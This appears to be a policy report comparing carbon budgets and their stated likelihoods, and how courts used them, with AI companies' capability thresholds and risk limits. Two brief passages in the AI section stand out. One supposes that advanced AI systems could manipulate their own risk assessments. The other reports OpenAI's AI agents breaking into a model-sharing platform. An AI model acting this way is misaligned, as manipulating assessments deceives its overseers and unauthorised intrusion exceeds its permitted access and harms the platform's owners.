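Lamboll and Rogelj looked for the effect in two simple climate models, MAGICC and FaIR. They took hundreds of emissions scenarios, compared each scenario's median peak warming with its chance of staying below 2°C, and fitted a curve to the results. They did this once with the models tuned to the knowledge that governments had when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and once with the models tuned to the IPCC reports of 2021–2022. The table gives the median peak warming, in °C, for each chance of staying below 2°C:

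| Model and state of knowledge | 66% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICC, 2015 | 1.83 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| MAGICC, 2021–2022 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| FaIR, 2015 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| FaIR, 2021–2022 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.58 |

Every median rose, but by less than 0.04°C. The largest increase, for MAGICC at 90 percent, is equivalent to about 80 GtCO2, or two years of emissions. In the formula above, that increase corresponds to a fall in the standard deviation from 0.36°C to 0.33°C.

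The two models differ by up to 0.02°C for the same year and likelihood, which is more than some of the increases. The later rows also use a newer collection of scenarios, so narrower uncertainty may not explain the whole change. The table is consistent with the argument, but the case for a large future drift depends on the arithmetic and on forecasts of learning.

### Trading the limit against the likelihood

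A government can make a rule stricter by lowering the warming limit or by raising the required likelihood, and different combinations can permit the same emissions. The International Energy Agency once interpreted "well below 2°C" as a 66 percent chance of staying below 1.8°C. Lamboll and Rogelj calculate that this means median warming of about 1.65°C, nearly the same as with an 83 percent chance of staying below 2°C.

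Such rules are equivalent only for as long as the uncertainty stays the same. The five rules below, calculated with the formula above, start out almost identical:

| Rule | Permitted median, standard deviation 0.36°C | Permitted median, standard deviation 0.18°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of staying below 1.65°C | 1.65°C | 1.65°C |
| 66% chance of staying below 1.80°C | 1.65°C | 1.73°C |
| 83% chance of staying below 2.00°C | 1.66°C | 1.83°C |
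| 90% chance of staying below 2.11°C | 1.65°C | 1.88°C |
| 99% chance of staying below 2.49°C | 1.65°C | 2.07°C |

As uncertainty shrinks, the rule that requires the highest likelihood loosens the most, because its strictness comes almost entirely from the margin for uncertainty. The 50 percent rule has no such margin to lose. The same arithmetic would apply to a limit on AI risk that required high confidence of avoiding a distant threshold.

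### A fixed median and what it gives up

Lamboll and Rogelj propose converting the likelihood into a median using the science of 2015, then holding that median fixed. Scientists would still revise the carbon budget whenever estimates of TCRE or past warming changed, but a narrower range around the same central estimate would no longer permit extra emissions.

They argue that "well below 2°C" has to mean more than a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C, so the median must be clearly lower than 1.83°C. An 83 percent chance gives a median of 1.63°C. Allowing for rounding and other interpretations in use, they arrive at a range of 1.65°C to 1.8°C. Gottfried Kirchengast, a climate scientist at the University of Graz, has separately proposed defining "well below 2°C" as below 1.7°C.

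The proposed range is 0.15°C wide, equivalent to about 330 GtCO2 or eight years of emissions, so governments would still have a large choice to make. The upper end is also close to the 66 percent reading that the argument rules out. According to Argus Media, UNEP's most optimistic scenario in 2026, in which countries carry out all their climate plans and net-zero targets, has an expected peak of 1.8°C. That would just comply with a limit at the upper end of the range but would exceed one at the lower end.

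A fixed median works less well if uncertainty grows. In the illustration, a median of 1.66°C gives an 83 percent chance of staying below 2°C. If the standard deviation doubled to 0.72°C, the chance would fall to 68 percent, but the fixed median would not require any extra cuts. An 83 percent rule would lower the permitted median to 1.31°C. That is below the 1.37°C that human-caused warming had already reached in 2025, so the rule would require net removal of CO2.

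Stated uncertainty sometimes grows, as it did when Lamboll and colleagues added the zero emissions commitment to their likelihoods. The 83 percent budget for 1.5°C turned negative, but the 50 percent budget hardly changed, so a government that looked only at the median would have had no reason to respond.

A limit with a fixed likelihood can also fail to reflect a longer upper tail. If the median stays at 1.66°C and only the upper half of the distribution becomes twice as wide, the chance of exceeding 2°C rises from 17 to 32 percent, and the chance of exceeding 2.5°C rises from 1 to 12 percent.

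Scientists also learn most slowly about the upper tail. *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity* estimated that observations could distinguish a climate sensitivity of 1.5°C from 3°C by 2030, but 4.5°C from 6°C only by 2065. In the study by Bauer and colleagues, thirty more years of data left the range for climate sensitivity at between 40 and 109 percent of its original width, depending on the true value, so in the worst case uncertainty grew. The range narrowed more slowly when sensitivity was high.

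The tail persists because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm fully, so scientists can learn little about eventual warming from a few decades of data. Bauer and colleagues found that scientists could learn the faster response, which causes most of this century's warming, about equally well whether it was high or low. The tail is therefore a greater danger for the long-term climate than for peak temperature this century.

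A government could guard against both problems by setting a fixed median and a minimum likelihood, then following whichever was stricter at the time. The median would become the stricter limit as uncertainty shrank, and the minimum likelihood would if uncertainty grew. Britain's Committee on Climate Change had a rule of this kind in 2008, with one condition for the middle of the warming range and another for extreme warming.

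### When a looser rule makes sense

People often reduce a safety margin when they know more, and are often right to. A traveller who allows an extra hour for traffic on the way to the airport can leave later once she has live traffic data. Her chance of missing the flight is no higher, and arriving early was of little use to her.

Climate change resembles this only if warming below the limit does little harm. In the illustration, a 90 percent rule keeps the chance of exceeding 2°C at 10 percent when the standard deviation halves. The chance of exceeding 2.2°C falls from 3 percent to less than 1 percent, but the chance of exceeding 1.75°C rises from 28 to 54 percent. People could emit more and be no worse off if only warming above 2°C did harm, but many would be worse off if every tenth of a degree does damage.

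Governments evidently don't regard warming just below 2°C as harmless, because they also promised to pursue 1.5°C. Lamboll and Rogelj base their argument on the wording of the Paris Agreement, not on estimates of damage. They argue that a temperature that settles just under 2°C is not "well below" it in any ordinary sense, however sure people are that it will rise no further. Their objection is strong for the Paris Agreement, but it would not automatically apply to a limit that marked a real threshold.

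Better knowledge allows either lower risk for the same emissions or more emissions for the same risk. Fixing the median turns the whole benefit into lower risk, while fixing the likelihood turns much of it into extra emissions. A government could reasonably want some of each, but under a fixed likelihood, routine scientific updates raise the allowed emissions without a decision that voters could contest.

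### Resetting emissions every five years

Some researchers would have governments rely less on forecasts and correct their course as the planet warms. Terhaar, Frölicher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive emission reduction approach to reach any global warming target*, designed a procedure for governments to repeat at each five-yearly review:

1. Estimate human-caused warming from temperature records, and subtract it from the target.
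2. Divide the remaining warming by the warming per tonne observed so far, to get a budget for all greenhouse gases and aerosols, expressed as CO2.
3. Spread that budget over the coming years along the smoothest possible curve.

In a University of Exeter news release, Fortunat Joos, one of the researchers, compared the procedure to a thermostat. A thermostat needs no information about how well the house is insulated, because it keeps adjusting the heating to the measured temperature.

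The team tested the procedure in nine versions of a simplified Earth system model, with climate sensitivities from 1.9°C to 5.7°C. In every version, warming came within 0.2°C of the target in the second half of this century. The emissions needed to achieve this varied. For a 2°C target, emissions reached net zero in 2070 in the central case, but the date ranged from 2050 to after 2300. A fixed carbon budget instead sets the emissions and leaves the temperature uncertain.

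Terhaar and colleagues also tried more cautious budgets, at the 67 and 83 percent levels. Warming still ended up at the target, but overshot it by less on the way, or not at all. Looser budgets, at 17 and 33 percent, led to the same final temperature with a larger overshoot. This is the convergence that Lamboll and Rogelj describe. When the budget is repeatedly reset, the chosen likelihood affects how far warming overshoots the target but not the final temperature.

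For a limit that people do not want to cross at all, Terhaar and colleagues suggest either a budget smaller than the median or a target about 0.2°C below the limit. A smaller budget reduces the risk of overshoot but does not keep the final temperature lower. A lower target does both. For a 2°C limit, the target would be 1.8°C, the top of the range proposed by Lamboll and Rogelj. In another test, the team used a target of 1.75°C until 2050 and then lowered it in steps to 1.5°C by 2100, and warming never exceeded 2°C.

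Unlike a thermostat, which can turn off the heating, governments have no quick way to cool the planet. In the simulations for 1.5°C, combined emissions of all gases had to fall to the equivalent of about −10 GtCO2 a year at their lowest, through CO2 removal, falling methane emissions or both. The procedure also does not show whether countries could cut emissions as fast as it requires.

Gasser and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for bad outcomes before they know whether they will occur. In their study, a planner who had to choose one path for all 600 versions of the Earth, with a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, reached net zero 35 years earlier than the median date for planners who knew which version they faced. For 2°C the difference was only three years. Gasser and colleagues accept that governments could revise such plans as knowledge improves, but doubt that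 it will improve fast enough to change what people should do in the next few years.

The value of acting early also depends on whether people can undo the damage. Gasser and colleagues measured the extra effort of planning for uncertainty by the price emitters would have to pay per tonne of CO2 in 2030. Planning for it raised this price by 138 percent when the aim was a 66 percent chance of keeping permafrost carbon losses below 30 percent. The price rose only slightly when the aim was to limit the speed of sea level rise, which is also very uncertain. If the sea rises too fast, people can still slow the rise later, but they cannot easily put carbon back into thawed ground.

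## What did governments and courts do with the stated likelihoods?

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether a climate law allowed too much CO2. The best available measure was a carbon budget for a 67 percent chance of staying within a warming limit, with large uncertainties that the 67 percent did not cover. The judges did not treat the figure as exact, but they required parliament to take it into account.

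### The German order of March 2021

The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions at least 55 percent below their 1990 level by 2030, and it set yearly limits until then. For later years, it required only that the government set further limits in 2025. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on four complaints against the Act in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The complainants included German minors, people living on Germany's coast, and people from Bangladesh and Nepal.

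Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations, but it sets no temperature limit. Parliament had named the Paris goal as the basis of the Act, so the court ruled that parliament was bound by that goal until it openly adopted another.

The judges needed a budget to compare a temperature goal with a list of yearly emissions. The German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU), a panel of seven professors who advise the federal government, had proposed one in *Using the CO2 budget to meet the Paris climate targets* (2020). The panel started from the IPCC's 2018 budgets, chose a 67 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, and gave Germany 1.1 percent of the total, based on its share of the world's population. That left Germany 6.7 GtCO2 from the start of 2020. With steady cuts, emissions would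 have to reach zero by 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Government advisors say Germany should base climate policy on CO2 budget*, while the government was aiming for 2050.

The Act's yearly limits added up to about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be CO2. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of the CO2 budget, enough for barely another year of emissions.

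The government objected that the IPCC's estimates were too uncertain to support such conclusions. It also argued that it used percentage cuts because countries had never agreed how to divide a global budget. According to the SRU's *Wie viel CO₂ darf Deutschland maximal noch ausstoßen* (2022), the court answered that percentage cuts presuppose a budget. Nobody can tell whether a 55 percent cut will keep warming within a limit without first working out the total emissions that the limit allows.

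The court listed the IPCC's figures for the uncertainty in the global budget: 400 GtCO2 either way for the climate's response, 250 either way for past warming, 250 either way for other gases, and up to 100 less for thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands. At a 1.1 percent share, the 400 GtCO2 alone could change Germany's 6.7 GtCO2 budget by more than 4 GtCO2. The court concluded that the budget could not serve as an exact benchmark.

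But the true budget could just as well be smaller than estimated. The court held that parliament has a special duty of care when evidence is uncertain and the damage may be irreversible. It must take account even of "mere indications pointing to the possibility of serious or irreversible impairments", if they are reliable enough. The IPCC's estimates were reliable enough, partly because the IPCC discloses how uncertain they are.

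The judges then applied two tests to the same numbers. One was whether the emissions limits up to 2030 broke the duty to protect the climate, and the judges could not establish a breach. Those limits would use nearly all of the 6.7 GtCO2 budget without exceeding it. The SRU had calculated that budget for 1.75°C of warming, but the law also allowed a slightly higher temperature limit.

The judges also asked how the limits would affect people's freedom after 2030. Nearly everything people do still causes some CO2 emissions, so a country that has used up its budget must restrict daily life severely and at short notice. The court ruled that one generation may not use up most of the budget and leave the next with drastic cuts. Here the complainants did not have to prove that the budget would run out. A considerable risk was enough to oblige parliament to take precautions, and parliament had taken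 too few. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the cuts after 2030, and required it to set the allowed amounts itself instead of leaving them to the government.

The court therefore relied on a probabilistic budget to require planning for the years after 2030, but did not find it strong enough to overturn the 2030 limits. For this reason, Buser (2022), a legal scholar at the Free University of Berlin, considered the practical result rather limited. *Bundesverfassungsgericht Klima-Revolution mit Schwächen*, from the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, objects that the court overlooked optimistic assumptions in the IPCC's budget, for example about climate sensitivity.

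The judges remarked that 1.75°C was not a particularly strict reading of the law, but made no similar remark about the 67 percent chance. If they had asked for an 83 percent chance, the budget would have been smaller and the 2030 limits might have exceeded it. A likelihood that no lawmaker had chosen may therefore have affected the outcome.

### Why the advisers chose 67 percent

The SRU explained in 2022 that, as a precaution, governments should aim to keep to the warming limit with high probability rather than count on the most favourable case. It said they should pick at most a middle value from the range of possible budgets, and preferably a low one. By this reasoning, the panel would accept no likelihood below 50 percent and would prefer a higher one, but this is not a reason to choose 67 percent over 83.

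The panel calculated budgets for a 50 percent and a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The SRU's 2024 update, *Where do we stand*, put the European Union's remaining budget at 8.7 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance and 4.9 GtCO2 for 67 percent. If the EU cut emissions steadily from the start of 2024, it would have to reach zero by 2030 to stay within the larger budget and by 2027 to stay within the smaller one.

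In *Stellungnahme des Sachverständigenrats für Umweltfragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025), an opinion for the constitutional court, the SRU panel described its choices of warming limit, likelihood, starting date and national share as generous to Germany. It therefore called its budget a ceiling and argued that anyone who preferred a larger one should justify it openly and disclose the assumptions.

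Germany's Expert Council on Climate Issues, another official adviser, checks whether the country will keep to the emission limits in the Act. The official projections it reviewed in 2024 gave no probabilities. The Expert Council on Climate Issues (2024) decided that it should base its verdict at least on a "50/50" path, one that emissions are as likely to exceed as to undershoot. This percentage describes uncertainty about Germany's future emissions, while the SRU's 67 percent describes uncertainty about the climate.

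The choice had consequences a year later, when the Expert Council could not determine, given the uncertainty, whether emissions in 2021–2030 would exceed the total allowed. The government therefore had no duty to adopt further measures. If the Act had required a 67 percent chance of compliance, a projection that close to the limit would have failed. The SRU criticised the Act for giving no instructions on how to handle uncertainty, such as whether to assume the worst case.

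In 2026 the Expert Council expected Germany to exceed the total by 60 to 100 million tonnes, according to a complainants' brief published by SFV (2026), a solar energy association. The government still did not have to act at once, because parliament had amended the Act in 2024 to require such a finding in two consecutive years first. The amendment let the government delay action because of uncertainty, which the constitutional court had treated as a reason for precaution.

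### Dividing the budget among countries

Each likelihood applies to a budget for the whole world's emissions, and climate science cannot determine what share of that budget a country may claim. One could divide the budget equally per person, give less to countries that have already emitted a lot or can afford faster cuts, or give more to countries whose economies still depend on fossil fuels.

The SRU divides by population and starts counting in 2016, when the Paris Agreement took effect. It then subtracts what Germany has emitted since. Its 2025 opinion also shows how other rules would change the German budget for a 67 percent chance of 1.75°C:

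| Rule for dividing the global budget | Germany's budget from 2025 (GtCO2) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares per person, counted from 1992 | Exceeded about five years ago |
| Equal shares per person, counted from 2016 | 2.5 |
| A share one-quarter larger, counted from 2016 | 4.8 |

Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992. If Germany disregarded all its past emissions and claimed 1.1 percent of the global carbon budget left in 2025, it could still emit about 5.2 GtCO2.

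These differences are much larger than the effect of changing the likelihood. For 1.5°C, raising the likelihood from 50 to 67 percent lowers the German budget by only 0.5 GtCO2, from −1.3 to −1.8. The budgets are negative because Germany had already emitted more than its share.

Countries can also undermine a global budget without disputing its likelihood. The SRU warned that if each country picks the allocation rule that gives it the most, the national shares will add up to far more than the global total. It therefore recommended a rule that every other country could also adopt. It conceded that equal shares per person are still generous to industrial countries, since Germany ranks fifth in the world for CO2 emitted since 1851.

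National emissions data are also uncertain. In 2025 German authorities raised their estimate of net emissions from land use in 2018–2023 by about 420 million tonnes, largely because a new survey found that the country's forests were releasing more carbon than they absorbed. That correction reduced Germany's budget by about as much as raising the stated likelihood from 50 to 67 percent.

### The Dutch and Swiss cases

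The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, sued the Dutch state for doing too little about climate change. The courts ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Lamboll and Rogelj list the 2018 appeal judgment among legal texts that cite figures based on the 66 percent reading of the 2°C goal. They also list a Dutch case against the oil company Shell and a 2023 European Parliament resolution.

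The Dutch courts encountered this reading in the evidence on how far emissions had to fall. The order set a percentage cut and a date, so the state could comply without anyone deciding whether a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C was acceptable. By that stage, the judges did not need to reopen that question.

The European Court of Human Rights came closer to requiring a budget in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that their government was failing to protect them from climate change. The court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not quantified its national emission limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise".

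They also set out what they would look for in any country's climate policy. A summary by GCHRAGD (2024), a human rights centre in Geneva, lists five requirements:

- a timeline for carbon neutrality and the overall remaining carbon budget
- intermediate targets for cutting emissions
- evidence of whether the country is meeting its targets
- regular updates of the targets
- timely and consistent action

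The list includes neither a required likelihood nor a rule for dividing the global budget. The court left the choice of measures to Switzerland, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, through which European governments monitor compliance with the court's judgments. Verfassungsblog, an online forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the judges also addressed the requirements to national courts, which can now apply them in their own climate cases.

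Switzerland replied that it had no CO2 budget because there was no agreed method for calculating one, and that its existing approach was similar to having one. It had made the same argument during the trial, according to the association's January 2025 submission, published by humanrights.ch (2025). In a separate submission, Fournier, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked the Committee of Ministers to have Switzerland quantify a national budget for 1.5°C, for example by the method of the European Union's scientific advisory board on climate change, and revise its climate law on that basis.

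As Switzerland argued, countries have not agreed on a method, but a government can still choose a likelihood and a share and defend them in public. The SRU had done this for Germany in 2020. The result of the calculation may be a bigger obstacle. Bluwstein (2026) argues that Switzerland's budget is already negative if it reflects the country's fair share, and almost exhausted even with equal shares per person. He calls this an implementation paradox, because a government that took a negative budget literally would have to apply an "emergency brake" that no state can bear.

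Germany's constitutional court may soon face a similar problem in deciding new complaints it received in 2024. By the method in the SRU's 2025 opinion, Germany has already emitted more than its share of the 1.5°C budget at either likelihood, and the emissions allowed under the Act would use up its 1.75°C budget in 2030. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), a law firm representing some of the complainants, also relies on a 2025 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which it reads as confirming 1.5°C as the limit that binds states. In July 2026 the firm reported new filings in the case, and the court had not yet ruled.

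Germany's Federal Administrative Court found the government's 2023 climate programme unlawful, according to a filing by the environmental organisation Germanwatch (2026). In a suit against car makers, the country's highest civil court declined to make companies responsible for future restrictions on people's freedom. It ruled that this responsibility lies mainly with the legislature, according to Mondaq's *Climate policy*.

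### Emissions did not follow the budgets

In November 2025, UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* reported that warming would likely exceed 1.5°C within the next decade. By September 2026, UNEP was calling the overshoot "unavoidable" and expected it within a few years, according to Scientific American's *U.N. admits exceeding the 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is ‘unavoidable’*.

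UNEP reached that conclusion while the remaining carbon budget for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was still 130 GtCO2. The two statements are compatible because "unavoidable" is a judgement about how fast people can still cut emissions.

News coverage sometimes omitted the likelihood. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reported that total emissions from 2026 onward could not exceed 130 billion tonnes if warming was to stay under 1.5°C. It did not mention that emitting this amount would still leave a 50% chance of exceeding the limit.

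Governments' policies are far from any of the 1.5°C budgets. The Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by a group that assesses national climate policies, gives the warming expected by 2100 under four assumptions:

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C |
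| Meet every target they have announced, including net zero | 1.9°C |

The group found that climate action had essentially stalled for five years. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, the world would have to cut emissions by about 4 percent a year until 2030, 7 percent in the early 2030s and 9 percent after that.

UNEP has kept 1.5°C as the "central benchmark for climate ambition", but according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026), it now sees the task as navigating overshoot rather than avoiding it. The SRU considers a carbon budget still useful after it has been exceeded, as a measure of debt. A country that publishes how far it has exceeded its share can press others to do the same, and the figure could help determine its responsibility for damage.

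### Did stating a likelihood make the budgets easier to ignore?

Nobody had a legal duty to keep the world within a carbon budget. The Paris Agreement sets no emission ceilings and lets each country decide its own contribution. If the IPCC had published a single figure without a likelihood, governments would have been just as free to exceed it, so the record is mainly evidence of weak enforcement.

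Germany also came closer to keeping limits that named a ministry and a deadline than to keeping its share of the 1.5°C budget. Until 2024, when a sector such as transport exceeded its yearly limit, the responsible ministry had three months to propose a remedy. In 2025 the SRU judged that the country was on course for its 2030 target, apart from land use, but had already overspent its share of that budget. Other causes, such as a weak economy, may also have lowered emissions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Parliament removed the binding limits for individual sectors in 2024, and the SRU expects this to make the country less likely to meet its targets.

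Stating the uncertainty had drawbacks. The German government used it as an argument against national budgets, and it kept the constitutional court from overturning the 2030 limits. A figure of 6.7 GtCO2 with no stated uncertainty might have looked like a firmer legal boundary, but the complainants' opponents could have attacked it as soon as the IPCC revised its estimates. The judges also trusted those estimates partly because the IPCC had been open about their limitations. Switzerland's objection and one of Germany's were about how to calculate or divide a national budget, so both would remain even if the global figure were certain.

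Stating likelihoods did not force anyone with authority to choose one. The SRU, the Expert Council and the complainants each picked a percentage, but parliament and the judges in these cases did not state a required likelihood. A government could therefore breach a budget without admitting that it had accepted worse odds.

### From budgets to net-zero targets

On a more favourable reading, the budgets changed policy even though emissions exceeded them. *Opportunities and challenges in using remaining carbon budgets to guide climate policy* calls the idea of a finite cap on total CO2 a compelling way to communicate what has to be done. Under such a cap, net emissions have to reach zero, so the 2050 target of "80 to 95 percent less" that Germany had before it adopted a neutrality target is not enough.

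Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that because the carbon budget is finite, the state has a duty to plan for climate neutrality. The amended Climate Change Act now sets 2045 as the date for neutrality instead of 2050. The European Court of Human Rights asked for both a carbon budget and a timeline for neutrality. The Climate Action Tracker projects that long-term targets would lower expected warming from 2.6°C to 2.1°C if governments meet them.

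It is hard to say how much of this is due to the budgets. Governments had already agreed in Paris to balance greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and many net-zero targets may follow from that promise.

A net-zero date also doesn't specify total emissions or the chance of staying within a temperature limit. If global emissions fall in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year at the start of 2026 to zero in 2050, they total about 500 GtCO2, which by the 2026 budgets gives a 50 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.7°C. If emissions instead stay level until 2038 and then fall to zero by the same date, they total about 760 GtCO2, and the chance drops to roughly one in four.

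## Do present limits on AI risk say how sure one must be?

AI companies usually set limits on their own models by naming an ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promising precautions once a model has it. They seldom state what probability of harm they would accept, or how sure they must be that the remaining risk is below it. Similarly, a country can adopt a net-zero date without stating the corresponding chance of staying within a warming limit.

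### Capability thresholds and risk limits

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the thresholds that companies had set for hacking. Amazon's, for example, is the point at which a model would let a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new security flaws and automate their exploitation. A company can test a model for such an ability.

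A risk limit concerns the harm itself. The current debate about such limits goes back largely to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems. The paper's example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Choosing those two numbers sets how much risk is too much.

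A required confidence adds a further demand. The figures in this table are invented:

| Rule | Example | What assessors must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Add safeguards once a model can break into well-protected systems unaided | The model's ability |
| Risk limit | The model must not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point | Also the attackers, the defences and the damage |
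| Risk limit with a required confidence | The same, and assessors must be 90 percent sure of it | Also how wrong the estimate could be |

Suppose the best estimate for a model is an increase of half a percentage point, but the true figure could easily be two points. Although the best estimate is within the risk limit, the limit alone doesn't settle whether to release the model, and a cautious company and a bold one could still disagree.

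Regulators in older industries set numerical risk limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators of American nuclear plants must show that the risk of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below one in a million. The American aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Experts who discussed similar limits for AI around the 2025 AI Action Summit stressed how hard they would be to set, according to an OECD article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

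Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm, and a capability matters only as a possible cause of it. They recommend that companies define risk limits and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions about a model, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

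A company that followed this advice would have to:

1. choose a harm and the largest increase in its probability that is acceptable
2. work out how an AI system could contribute to that harm, and what else would have to go wrong
3. estimate what level of ability would push the risk up to the limit, given the safeguards in place
4. test its models for that ability

The third step has the same role as TCRE in a carbon budget, but there is no established ratio for converting a model's ability into a probability of harm. A capability threshold derived this way could therefore be far too high or too low. The company would still have written down which risk the threshold was supposed to prevent, so critics could dispute the estimate separately from the value judgement.

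Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators should ultimately set risk limits, and that the limits should influence decisions more directly if risk estimates improve. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and that companies have to prove they meet it.

Companies have a practical reason to prefer capability thresholds. A developer can test its model within weeks, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on criminals, defenders and rival models that the developer doesn't control. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such frameworks aim to keep risks "within tolerable levels". It gives the "nascent understanding of AI risk" as one reason why thresholds are hard to set. A few months later, *Survey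 on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

### How Anthropic words its standard

The fullest framework in late 2026 is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, lists several capability thresholds and describes what every developer should be able to show at each one. One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. It says their developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm".

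That sentence has almost the form that Koessler and her co-authors proposed, since it limits an increase in the likelihood of a harm. But it uses "significantly" and "strong" instead of a number of percentage points and a required level of confidence. AI developers have no shared scale like the IPCC's for turning such words into probabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers' views of good risk assessment may differ greatly.

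The policy requires better evidence when the stakes are higher. Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" at the threshold for AI systems that automate research. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate the results. "Very high" is stricter than "strong", but it is unclear whether either means 80 percent confidence or 99 percent.

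Anthropic does use numbers to define capability thresholds. It will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two, and automated research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy also had a numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer meant to keep models from reaching a dangerous level before the company noticed. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed. This reasoning resembles the case against publishing 90 percent carbon budgets when scientists can barely tell them from 80 percent budgets. It is a fair objection to the number six, but without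 any number, outsiders cannot check whether the margin has shrunk.

The standard is also less binding than it was. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has presented the strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

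Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company must bring in an outside reviewer, who can publish any disagreements, if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information essential for judging the risk. Readers get much more reasoning from this process than from a bare percentage, but they have no figure set in advance to compare the conclusion with.

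### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. The company undertakes not to release a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, the same condition also applies during development. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post about the framework's second version, describes this group as assessing the residual risk and advising whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". OpenAI does not attach a probability of harm or a required confidence to either phrase.

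The Critical threshold had its first real use in 2026. For hacking, a model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI first announced that its model Astra might be that capable. After further tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and it required stronger safeguards. The threshold thus had consequences, even though it is only a stand-in for risk. At both stages, OpenAI expressed its certainty in words. A company that had stated how sure it must be would have known in advance how to treat a model that might have crossed the threshold.

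OpenAI is revising these rules after its AI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone attaching a probability to OpenAI's limits would first have to establish which definition applied.

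Google DeepMind comes a little closer to the language of risk. Jackson and colleagues quote version 3.0 of its framework, in which a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is normally calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity and adding up the results. Google DeepMind gives no figure for either probability or severity, only the word "severe".

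Among the smaller developers, Magic came closest to stating a probability. One of its thresholds describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science student, three months and $1 million of computing power. A model crosses it if such an attacker would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". This would be a testable claim about risk if it gave a percentage instead of "substantial". Meta starts from harmful outcomes, such as widespread fraud by AI, and calls its limits risk thresholds. They cover how cheaply or quickly an attack could succeed, but not how likely the attack is.

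### What the law adds

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring companies to estimate these risks. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code requires signatories to model and estimate serious risks to society. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define the term and experts do not agree on what it means.

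Whatever confidence is required, two companies could use different methods on the same model, reach different probabilities and both claim to have followed the code. Climate researchers had a similar problem with early carbon budgets until they agreed on a list of terms to estimate separately.

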